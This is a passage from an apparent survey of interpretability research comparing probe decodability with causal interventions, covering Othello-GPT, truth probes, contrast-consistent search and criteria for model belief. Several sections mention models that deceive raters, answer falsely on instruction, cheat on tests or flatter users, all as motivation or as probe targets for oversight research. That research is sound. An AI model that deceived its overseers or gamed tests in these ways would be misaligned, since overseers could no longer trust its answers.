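Removing both copies shows that the output depends completely on c. Setting a to 1 when c is 0 also reveals the dependence, because either copy is sufficient to turn the output on. Removing only one copy changes nothing, since neither is necessary on its own, so a researcher who tested them one at a time might wrongly conclude that the network does not use c.

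If the output were ReLU(a + b − 1), the pattern would be reversed. Removing one copy would turn the output off, but setting one copy to 1 would not turn it on. A researcher who can't rule out redundancy should therefore test both removal and insertion, and should edit suspected copies together.

Linear erasure removes everything that linearly predicts c from the activation it edits, including duplicate copies, but it misses copies at other layers or token positions. Elazar and colleagues found that later layers of BERT could recover much of the erased information. When they erased the coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with all words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points.

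*LEACE* describes a procedure called concept scrubbing, which erases a concept from every layer in turn, fitting each erasure to activations that the earlier ones have changed. Scrubbing parts of speech from LLaMA-7B raised its average prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure left it at 0.69. A cruder erasure method raised it to 3.24, so the size of the estimated effect depended on how much else the edit removed.

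### Backup pathways

Some components become active only when another one fails. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence of such backup behavior in language models. For example, suppose a = c, a backup unit computes ReLU(c − a), and the output is the sum of the two. On ordinary inputs, the backup unit is 0 and the output comes entirely from a. If a researcher sets a to 0, the backup unit rises to c and the output stays the same.

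The remedy here is to hold the backup unit at its usual value of 0 while removing a. The output then falls to 0 when c is 1, which shows that a was producing it. Looking for a second copy of c would not help, because a probe for c would find nothing in the backup unit.

A researcher who wants to disable a behavior needs to let the backup respond, since this shows whether the network can still produce the behavior without a. Holding the backup fixed shows whether a contributes on ordinary inputs, so it suits a researcher who wants to know what the model normally uses.

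### Activations outside their normal range

An edit can change the model's output by creating an activation that no real input would produce. Suppose a unit a is 0 or 1 on every real input, and a later unit computes ReLU(a − 2). The later unit is 0 on all of those inputs, but steering a to 5 raises it to 3, which may change the model's output.

Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that edited activations may fall outside the model's normal range, and they found that steering often made the text less coherent. They therefore report coherence alongside success, and compare methods at equal edit sizes instead of equal values of α, because α has no common scale across methods. A researcher can also limit the edit to the distance between the two class averages and check that even small edits have an effect in the expected direction.

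Patching uses values from real inputs, which helps keep activations natural, but it can still combine those values in unnatural ways. In the network with two copies, patching the value of a from an input with c = 1 into one with c = 0 gives (1, 0), a pair that never occurs normally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) is devoted to this general problem. When a concept has several copies, patching all of them keeps the activation closer to normal.

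### Dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues describe a way in which patching a direction can succeed even though the model does not use that direction. It requires two directions in the same activation:

- A disconnected direction varies with the concept, but no later layer reads it.
- A dormant direction can affect the output, but it has the same value on both inputs.

Suppose the first unit is disconnected and holds the concept, while the second is dormant and always 0. The network outputs the second unit. Input A then has the activation (1, 0), input B has (0, 0), and both outputs are 0. Now patch B along v = (1, 1)/√2, which lies halfway between the two units. The projections of A and B onto v are 1/√2 and 0, so the patched activation is

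(0, 0) + (1/√2)·(1, 1)/√2 = (0.5, 0.5)

The output rises to 0.5 because the patch moves half of the difference between A and B, which comes from the disconnected unit, into the dormant unit. This makes it look as if the network uses the concept along v, but the concept never affects the output on ordinary inputs.

Distributed alignment search can select a direction that the model does not normally use, because it chooses directions for their effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in an MLP layer of a language model that earlier work had concluded contributed almost nothing to the task. They expect the problem to be common in MLP layers, where many directions in the hidden activations do not affect the layer's output, and less common in the residual stream.

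One simple check is to patch the whole activation. In the example, this turns B into (1, 0) and leaves the output at 0, so the effect of patching v disappears. Another simple check is to remove the disconnected part of v and patch along the remaining direction, (0, 1). A and B do not differ along this direction, so this patch also does nothing.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that patching a whole activation might also have no effect because two directions in it both carry the concept to the output but cancel each other. Patching only one direction would then reveal a real pathway. They consider it implausible that so many MLP layers would contain such pairs.

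Zhengxuan Wu and other developers of distributed alignment search published a reply in January 2024. They argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it would also reject intuitive explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the method, but agreed that the examples had advanced the field.

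The dispute is mainly about when to call a successful patch an illusion. If using a direction means depending on it for ordinary inputs, the model in the two-unit example does not use v, because v affects the output only after the patch activates a unit that is otherwise constant. In a large model, a researcher has to trace which later components respond to the patch and check whether they also vary with the concept without it.

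## Experiments in which decodability and use agree or come apart

Several experiments have tested whether a network uses information that probes can decode from it. In some, editing the activations along a probe's direction changed the output as expected for the concept, but in others the decoded information had little or no effect, even though the probes were accurate. Decodability and use agree most clearly when the measured behavior depends directly on the concept, but the results also depend on where and how the researchers edited the activations.

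### Board positions in Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A legal move traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. The legal moves therefore depend on what is on each square.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the earlier moves. The training data was 20 million games of random legal moves, and the network was given neither the rules nor the board. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Nonlinear probes classified each square as black, white or empty with an error of 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% in an untrained copy.

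In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used linear probes that labelled discs as the current player's or the opponent's. These labels had worked much better than black and white. On an untrained network, such probes were about 35% accurate.

Both teams edited the contents of one square. Li and colleagues adjusted the activation by gradient descent until their nonlinear probe gave the new contents, and repeated this at each layer from the middle of the network onward. Nanda and colleagues simply added a linear probe's direction at each layer. If the edited board had N legal moves, they compared these with the network's top N predictions and counted the missing legal moves and the illegal ones:

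| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's color, nonlinear probe | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| The same, on boards that legal play can't produce | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's color, linear probe | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Empty a square, linear probe | 2.73 | 0.02 |

This is strong evidence of use because each edit had to produce a particular new set of legal moves, which merely disrupting the network would not have done. The network also can't have memorized responses to boards that never occur in legal play.

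In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that they learned very similar board features. The board representation is therefore not specific to one architecture.

### Truth probes with similar accuracy and different effects

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested whether moving an activation along a truth probe's direction makes LLaMA-2 treat a false statement as true. The experiment had four steps:

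1. Use activation patching to find where the truth of a statement affects the model's later answer. One such place was the end of the statement, including the period.
2. Train a probe there on one set of statements, such as those about cities.
3. Scale the probe's direction so that adding it moves the probe's score from the average for false statements to the average for true ones.
4. Give the model statements about the meanings of Spanish words, each followed by "This statement is:". Add the direction to the activations of false statements and subtract it from those of true ones.

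They measured the model's preference D, which is the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". For false statements, the size of the effect is

(D_edited − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

where each D is an average over statements. Suppose D is normally −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones. If the edit raises the figure for false statements to 0.42, the effect is 1.02/1.2 = 0.85. An effect of 1 means that the model labels the edited false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels real true ones.

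Marks and Tegmark compared logistic regression with mass-mean probes, whose direction is the difference between the average activations of true and false statements:

| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
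| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The truth probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but in the 13B model, intervening with the mass-mean direction trained on cities had about five times the effect of intervening with the logistic regression direction. Marks and Tegmark explain that logistic regression tilts its direction away from other features that overlap with truth. The tilt helps the probe detect truth but makes the direction less effective for changing the model's representation of it, as with the separate probe and representation vectors for "cat". A researcher who tried only logistic regression on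 the 13B model might have concluded that the model hardly uses its representation of truth.

The probes in the last two rows learned to distinguish likely from unlikely endings of nonfactual text, and they were generally poor at classifying truth. Their mass-mean direction still had a large effect, perhaps because truth and text probability correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish statements. Part of the effect of the truth directions could therefore come from text probability.

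Plausibility probably does not explain all of the effect. Among negated statements about cities, true ones tend to be less probable (a correlation of −0.63), so training on both affirmative and negated statements should reduce the role of plausibility. The resulting mass-mean direction had a larger effect than the direction from likely text in both models. Editing negated Spanish statements would be a more direct test, because the correlation between truth and probability is stronger there (−0.89).

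### Properties that the training task did not require

A network can encode information that does not help with its training task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some encoders only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, and others on the same number of ordinary pairs. In the first group's training data, tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. The researchers repeated the experiment with the grammatical number of the subject and of the object.

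The table shows probe accuracy, in percent, for an LSTM that averages its states over the sentence. Chance is 50%.

| Property | Pretrained embeddings, property varied | Pretrained embeddings, property constant | Random embeddings, property varied | Random embeddings, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

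Holding the property constant in training made almost no difference to probe accuracy. Much of the information came from the pretrained word embeddings, since accuracy fell sharply when the embeddings started from random values and were trained only on the task. Even with those embeddings, the probes stayed above chance, whether or not the property varied in training.

This experiment shows that probe accuracy does not reliably indicate what a training task requires. It is weaker evidence that the networks did not use tense, because Ravichander and colleagues did not edit any activations. A network trained only on past-tense sentences might still respond to tense on other inputs. The labels were also imperfect, because the rule for selecting past-tense sentences agreed with the standard probing labels about 89% of the time. The probes had a hidden layer, so the results are not strictly about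 linear decodability.

Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task that avoids some of these problems. The network had to decide whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter, and a "c" appeared at a random later position in half of the strings. Here the irrelevant property did vary during training. Probes detected the "c" well above chance, although less accurately in smaller networks. Yet the "c" almost certainly has little effect on the output of a network that solves the task, because the correct answer doesn't depend on it.

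### Depth and matching in bracket sequences

Several related variables can be calculated exactly for a string of brackets such as "([{}])". The top of the stack is the most recent unclosed opening bracket, which the next closing bracket must match. Depth is the number of brackets open at a given point. Distance is the number of steps between two brackets in the tree formed by the nesting.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on bracket sequences and tested whether they chose the right closing bracket when the matching opening bracket was at least ten positions back. The models were 98–100% accurate.

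Probes on the 64-dimensional activations predicted depth with a correlation of 0.67. Distance was much less decodable, with a correlation of 0.35, and always predicting the average would have given a smaller squared error than the probe did. The top of the stack was perfectly decodable from the activations and was also visible in the second layer's attention, which placed about 98% of its weight on the matching opening bracket.

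The interventions had very different effects on long-distance accuracy:

- Removing the depth direction made no difference in harder versions of the task, where the models learned more bracket types or deeper nesting.
- Removing two directions for distance also made no difference, while removing two random directions lowered accuracy by 20 points.
- Blocking attention to the top of the stack lowered accuracy by 97 points in the harder versions, compared with 1 point for a random position.

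The network therefore needs the top of the stack to choose a closing bracket. But removing this variable's direction from the residual stream did much less damage than blocking attention, even though the probe on the residual stream decoded the variable perfectly.

The model may still use depth or distance earlier in its computation, to direct its attention. Sharma and colleagues took the probes' directions from the final layer's output and appear to have removed them there, after attention had already found the matching bracket. When they instead removed these directions from the queries and keys, the vectors that determine where attention goes, attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89.

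The test could also miss a model's use of depth to predict whether the next bracket will close, because long-distance accuracy measures only how well the model predicts which bracket closes. Depth helps to predict whether a bracket will close because the strings had a maximum depth, at which the next bracket has to be a closing one.

### Information in the wrong place or at the wrong time

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches between decodability and use in both directions within one network. They fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count the black shapes in images containing one to ten of them, which it learned to do without error. The network computes an activation, or token, for each patch of the image, plus a CLS token that collects information for the final answer.

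To test use, they took an image with two objects and removed one of them to make a second image. They then copied the token of the remaining object from one image to the other. That object looks the same in both, so copying its token should change the answer only if the token contains something about the rest of the scene. They did the same with the CLS token:

| Layers | Probe for the count, object token | Effect of copying object token | Probe for the count, CLS token | Effect of copying CLS token |
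|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Low accuracy | None | Low accuracy | None |
| Middle | Rising, but below 90% | Answer changes to the other image's count | Above 90% | None |
| Final | Above 90% | None | Above 90% | Answer changes to the other image's count |

Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers, attention is still moving information from the object tokens to the CLS token. A count copied into the CLS token then would have little effect if later layers overwrote it. By the final layers, the CLS token already contains the information needed for the answer, and attention no longer draws on the object tokens. They call this explanation preliminary, but it fits the architecture, because an object token can influence the answer only through attention in a later layer.

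The middle-layer object tokens are less clear evidence that a network uses what a probe can't read. Copying a token replaces everything in it, so the effect need not come from a representation of the exact count. With larger numbers of objects, copying one token often changed the answer by less than expected, such as from 1 to 2 when it should have risen to 4. The probes may also have had too little training data. If they used the 1,000 images that Huang and Chang describe, they had 750 training examples for 768-dimensional activations.

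A similar delay occurs in language models. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examined where a model represents its conversation partner's expertise and where that representation affects its output. When the model had to infer the expertise, probes worked best at layer 8, but editing the representation there had no effect. The same edit in the second half of the network recovered most of the expected effect, starting near layer 36. There was no delay when the prompt stated the expertise directly.

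Probes also can't show where a concept matters if they are equally accurate at every layer. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), probes on Chameleon-7B, a model that processes both images and text, reached their maximum score at every layer, even though the causal effect was concentrated around layer 5.

### Which parts of a truth probe affect the answer

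*Decodability is Not Causality* describes a truth probe whose direction affects the model's answers, although the features best aligned with the probe were often not the ones that drove behavior. The researchers studied the probe at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using prompts that told the model to answer incorrectly when asked whether a statement was true. The probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing its whole direction flipped the model's answer on 18.1% of statements, compared with 0.7% for removing 16 random features.

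A sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features approximated each activation as a sum of a few of them. The researchers ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe's weights, and again by how much a small change in each would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

They then removed groups of features and counted how many answers flipped. Removing 16 of the features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the edits had not made its output incoherent.

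The shared features had an advantage because the researchers chose them partly for their predicted influence on the answer. But this does not fully explain the result, since the features with the highest predicted influence flipped only 5.4% of answers by themselves. A small change in a feature might have a large effect even if the feature is usually inactive, and removing an inactive feature does nothing.

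The gap was also smaller on held-out data. When the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, probe-only features 8.5% and random features 1.0%. The 27% figure also depends on the number of features. The flip rate peaked at 31% with 96 shared features and fell to 10% with 126, because the lowest-ranked features pushed the answer in the opposite direction.

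Removing the shared features did not make the model more honest. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, while accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Some of this imbalance arose because the model had originally answered "True" 710 times, but "True" answers also changed at a higher rate, 12% compared with 4% for "False" answers.

This method works only if the autoencoder preserves the information the probe uses. The researchers also tried it on a probe for code that cheats on its tests, but the autoencoder's approximation retained only 26% of that probe's score. Removing features barely affected the probe's output on the original activations, so the experiment could not show which features mattered.

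### Directions that steer a model but are not necessary

An independent researcher, working alone, proposed in 2026 that safety probes should also pass a necessity check. A direction might detect a behavior and steer it, yet the behavior might continue when the direction is removed. The researcher tested directions for refusal and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Adding or subtracting each direction changed how often the behavior occurred, but removing it had mixed results:

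| Model and behavior | Removing the difference between class averages | Removing the logistic regression direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Behavior fell | Behavior fell |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Behavior rose by 3 percentage points | Behavior fell |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Behavior fell | No clear effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | Did not work | Did not work at three of four training checkpoints |

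In Mistral-7B, the direction given by the difference between class averages detected refusal no better than chance (AUROC 0.49). The clearest mismatches between decodability and use are therefore in Gemma-2 and in Llama-3's sycophancy.

The researcher's explanation is that the difference between averages can include a confound, such as formality or sentence length. To reduce this, they removed the direction of greatest variation within each class before calculating the difference. For Gemma-2, removing the corrected direction lowered refusals by 17 percentage points.

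Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean directions usually had larger effects than those from logistic regression, but for Gemma-2's refusals, the uncorrected difference between averages failed where logistic regression succeeded. The proposed check uses the similarity between the corrected and uncorrected directions to choose which one to remove. The researcher set the check's similarity cutoff using the same few results, so it still needs testing on other behaviors and models.

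### Why the results differ

The experiments differ mainly in whether the measured behavior required the concept. Othello-GPT has to predict legal moves, which depend on the board. Marks and Tegmark prompted models to judge whether statements were true. By contrast, tense never varied in one of Ravichander and colleagues' training sets, and a model can choose the right closing bracket without using the nesting depth.

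An unlabeled concept may also be useful to a model that never has to output it. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. The network first memorized individual facts, then learned to separate true from false statements linearly. This reduced its prediction error, because the truth of one statement helped to predict the next.

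An edit to information that a model needs can still fail if it is made at the wrong token or layer. A counting network needs the count, for example, but changing the count in the CLS token at the middle layers has no effect. This explains some of the apparent disagreements between probes and interventions.

The experiments also differ in the type of edit they used. The Othello and truth experiments tested sufficiency by moving activations toward a new value, while the bracket experiment and the 2026 check tested necessity by removing directions. Some of the refusal and sycophancy directions passed the sufficiency test but failed the necessity test. If researchers had only steered those models, decodability and use would have appeared to agree.

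A misleading success is less likely with the Othello edits because their effects must be more specific. Pushing a model toward "TRUE" changes a choice between two answers, which many directions might do. An edit to one square of the board has to add some legal moves and remove others while leaving the rest unchanged.

### Whether redundancy could explain the failed edits

If removing a concept does not change a network's behavior, the network may have another way to produce that behavior. This happened even in the Othello-GPT experiments, where probes and edits agreed. When Li and colleagues changed a disc's color at one layer, the next layer restored the original color in the example they illustrate. The new color persisted only when they repeated the edit at later layers. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers to change the predictions reliably. A single-layer edit could therefore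 have wrongly suggested that Othello-GPT does not use the board.

Othello-GPT may also have more than one way to find a legal move. Late in the game, its predictions were often correct at an earlier layer than its representation of the full board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler information, such as which squares are empty, may be enough when few squares remain. But editing the board representation at this stage still reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network can use the board even when it may not need all of it.

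Language models can compensate for edits too. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that disabling one attention layer during factual recall increased the effect of another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found compensation in several models on ordinary text, although it was incomplete and varied between attention heads. Compensation can therefore make an important component look less important than it is, without hiding its importance completely.

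A model can also compensate for a removed component without a backup copy. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that some components normally lower the score of the model's answer, and lower it less when the components that raise it are removed. Suppose one component adds 5 to the score and another responds by subtracting 2. Removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 3.

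Redundancy can't explain Ravichander and colleagues' results, because they did not remove any information. It could explain some of the failed removals in the 2026 check, as its author acknowledges. In the bracket models, though, the damage from editing queries and keys suggests that the failed removals missed an earlier use of the information.

Many tokens in the counting network contain the count, so copying only one of them is a weak test. Huang and Chang could copy the CLS token and all the object and background tokens together in the middle layers. If the answer then changed, the earlier failure would be due to the tokens left unedited, though this edit would still not isolate the count.

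Sharma and colleagues used a joint edit of this kind on small transformers they had trained to match verbs to subjects. Probes for whether the subject was singular or plural were at least 99% accurate. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced the model's accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. In the fourth, some of the information traveled through the first layer instead, and the model's accuracy fell sharply only when they blocked both layers.

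## What probes show about a model's knowledge and beliefs

A network may use the information that a probe decodes without knowing or believing anything in the ordinary sense. Many researchers who train truth probes still hope to read a model's knowledge, because its output is unreliable evidence of it. A model trained to imitate text may repeat common misconceptions, and a model trained on human ratings may learn to make errors that the raters can't detect. If a probe could find what a model takes to be true, people could check the model's answers even on questions that are too hard for them.

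### Contrast-consistent search

An ordinary truth probe needs true and false labels, which nobody can supply for questions that people can't answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to train a probe without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It has five steps:

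1. Turn each yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into a contrast pair. One text, x⁺, is the question followed by "Yes", and the other, x⁻, is the question followed by "No".
2. Run the model on both texts and save the activations.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". The aim is to remove the difference between the two words, so that the main remaining difference within a pair is which text is true.
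4. Fit a probe p = σ(w·h + b) that minimizes the average over all pairs of [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².
5. Answer "yes" to a question if the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) is above 0.5.

The first term of the loss measures consistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second measures confidence, and without it a probe could reach zero loss by giving 0.5 to everything:

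| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

CCS training pushes the probe's probabilities toward 0 and 1 even if the model itself is unsure. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) therefore argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that CCS could at best reveal which statements a model accepts, not how confident it is. The loss also stays the same if p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) are swapped, so it can't distinguish "true" from "false". Burns and colleagues chose whichever labeling was more accurate, so CCS never scores below 50%.

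Averaged over five models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. A second test started each prompt with questions and false answers to make the models answer wrongly. This worked on only one model, UnifiedQA, and the accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS stayed accurate on that model (82.1% before and 83.8% after), as one would hope of a method that reads knowledge instead of output.

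However, Burns and colleagues mention in a footnote that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect on the models. UnifiedQA may therefore have been reacting to an unfamiliar format rather than imitating false answers. CCS was also robust only on the encoder's activations. The encoder is the part of UnifiedQA that processes the question. On the activations of the decoder, which produces the answer, CCS's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

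### Why the loss does not single out knowledge

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to be consistent across negations. But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe based on any yes-or-no property of the questions can achieve zero on the loss that Burns and colleagues used.

Let h(q) be 1 if question q has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. A probe with p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q) makes both terms of the loss zero, because one probability is 1 and the other is 0 for every question. The probe's answer to each question is h(q), and the same construction works for any other function h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. A second theorem shows that any CCS probe can be converted into one that gives arbitrary answers with the same loss, provided the loss treats high and low probabilities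 symmetrically.

The theorems do not guarantee that a linear probe can express every h, or that training would find one that does. The counting argument for random labels suggests that a linear probe often can express h. With 600 contrast pairs there are 1,200 activations, so in a space of 5,120 dimensions a linear probe could typically fit any h that takes both values. The probe that CCS finds then depends on which features are most salient.

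Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding distractions to the prompts, mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. In one experiment, each prompt contained a film review and a claim that the review was positive or negative, followed by a random word, "Banana" or "Shed". CCS and two other unsupervised methods fell to 50% accuracy on the review's sentiment. The other two methods, based on principal components and clustering, usually predicted the random word instead. CCS predicted the word perfectly in many runs but not in others, although the runs differed only in the probe's starting weights.

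A probe for the random word alone would have a high loss, because "Banana" appears in both texts of a contrast pair and the probe would give both the same score. To get a low loss, these probes must have detected the XOR of the random word and the claimed sentiment, which is the kind of apparently useless combination that Marks's probes decoded from LLaMA-2-13B. The correctness of the claim has the same logical form, since it depends on whether the claimed sentiment matches the actual one. The loss doesn't favor either combination.

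In a more realistic version, the prompt included a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive." The unsupervised probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have detected whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared in two places, rather than representing Alice's opinion as such.

In another experiment, the prompt did not state Alice's opinion. It showed her classifying texts correctly except when they were about companies, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, though they remained fairly accurate on other topics. The two simpler methods were less affected.

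One possible response is to add more consistency requirements. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because representing what many different people believe would help a model predict internet text, and each person's beliefs may be about as consistent as the model's own. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) instead changes the normalization step. It notes that subtracting the averages removes the most salient difference within a contrast pair, but that the next most salient difference need not be knowledge.

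Logistic regression trained on labels worked well in all these experiments, so the distractions had not removed the correct answers from the activations. But the labels record what people consider correct, and Farquhar and colleagues note that no well-defined procedure exists for labeling what a model knows.

### Truth probes that fail on negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann, two philosophers, found that labeled truth probes have a similar problem. They reconstructed a method by Azaria and Mitchell (2023), which trains a small nonlinear network on the activations of true and false statements. The statements covered topics such as animals, cities and inventions, and each test used a topic that was absent from training. Levinstein and Herrmann then added "not" to some of the statements. The table gives the range of accuracies over three layers of a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters:

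| Test topic | Ordinary statements | Negated, with no negations in training | Negated, with negations from the other topic in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

For the last column, the training data also included the ordinary versions of the test statements. A probe that tracked the model's beliefs should have passed this test easily, if the model processed the negated statements correctly. A probe that ignored "not" altogether would have scored about 18% on the negated facts, so these probes probably read a mixture of features.

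CCS did no better on pairs of statements and their negations. Its loss was close to zero, but its accuracy was only 50–57%. At two of the three layers, the probes had mostly learned which statements contained a negation. At the last layer, they gave ordinary statements an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035. CCS subtracts each group's average activation to prevent this, but equal averages only stop linear probes from separating the groups, and these probes had a hidden layer of 100 units.

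More varied training data would fix particular failures like these, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that it can't fix all of them, because researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled. Many other properties coincide with truth on those statements, such as "true and easy to verify online", "commonly believed" or "accepted by scientists". These properties differ from truth on disputed questions, for which there are no reliable labels.

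They also argue that accurate probabilities from a probe need not be the model's own. Their example is a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about stock prices. The forecaster predicts the opposite of whatever the uncle says and is always right. These forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's views but do not express them, and the uncle would not use the forecasts to buy stocks. A probe can likewise turn a model's systematic errors into correct answers.

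### Conditions for representing something

Harding sets three conditions for activations to represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and the representation must be capable of error. Harding regards these conditions as building blocks that different theories can develop, not as a complete definition.

The possibility of error matters because a representation should help explain a model's failures as well as its successes. Harding gives the example of a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. One explanation is that the model misclassified "waltzes" as a verb, but this explanation works only if the model's activations can misrepresent a word's part of speech.

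Information alone can't determine whether an internal state is mistaken. Baker and colleagues describe a person wearing prisms that shift the visual scene, who reaches left for an object on the right. The person's internal state carries as much information about the object's position as anyone else's, because a decoder could correct for the shift. We can call the state mistaken only by looking at how the person uses it.

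A researcher could test a truth probe the same way on statements that the model gets wrong. If the probe's score agrees with the model's wrong answers, and moving the activation to the correct side of the probe's decision boundary fixes those answers, this suggests that the model represented the statements incorrectly. A probe trained for maximum accuracy is poorly suited to this test because it may classify statements correctly even when the model gets them wrong.

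*Representation in large language models* (2025) agrees with Harding about information and gives use a closely related role, but does not require that a representation be capable of error. It argues that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain a system's successes and failures, so a test for representation need not include the possibility of misrepresentation.

### Criteria for belief

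Belief requires more than representing a grammatical property, because people expect beliefs to fit together and to influence many kinds of behavior. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the decoded beliefs are mostly true on subjects where the model should have true beliefs.
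- **Coherence:** they are consistent across negations, paraphrases and logical combinations such as "A and B".
- **Uniformity:** the same decoding method works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on the representation, in the way one would expect of a belief, to decide what to output.

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy even though beliefs can be false. They compare studying a model to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. An interpreter must first assume that the speaker is mostly right about obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, and can look for mistaken beliefs later. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, but it is much harder to establish what a model should reasonably conclude from its training data.

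They also suggest including claims about which a model could have no reasonable opinion, such as "the number of stars in the Milky Way is even." A probe with only two possible outputs must classify such a claim as true or false, even if the probability is close to one half. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that existing truth probes rest on flawed assumptions and propose a probe with more than two classes.

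Neither accuracy nor coherence alone shows that a probe tracks truth. The probes that failed on negations had been accurate on ordinary statements, and many features other than truth satisfy the consistency rule behind CCS. Even requiring a probe's outputs to obey all the laws of probability would not isolate truth. For any property P, the probability that a statement is true and has P, plus the probability that it is false or lacks P, equals 1, so "true and commonly believed" is as consistent across negation as "true".

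The evidence is mixed on whether models represent truth uniformly across subjects and kinds of statement. Herrmann and Levinstein cite Marks and Tegmark's finding that the truth direction can differ even between ordinary and negated statements about cities. But *How well do truth probes generalise?* tested about 1,500 linear probes on 18 datasets with a chat version of LLaMA-2-13B, and in the middle and later layers, 36% of the probes reached over 80% of the accuracy of the best probe trained on the test dataset. The probe that generalized best, which was trained to recognize the topics of short texts, averaged 92.8%.

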